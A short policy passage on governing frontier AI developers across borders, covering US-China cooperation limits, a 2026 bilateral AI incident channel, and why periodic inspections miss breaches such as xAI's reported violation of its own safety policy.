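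Few governments can expect to inspect a foreign developer soon. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks binding agreements with real force between the United States and China are probably not possible now, and suggests that each country improve safety separately. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating the two countries' dialogue as an arms control negotiation.

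China and the US agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The proposal came amid deep mistrust and accusations of AI theft (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). The channel could warn a government about an accident, but it wouldn't show which developers were likely to have one.

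Inspectors would also see only what was there on the days they visited. Stein-Perlman noticed that xAI had broken its safety policy because he was constantly reading its documents. A government with its own inspectors could still use someone like him between visits, though it would need his report of the breach rather than a percentage score.
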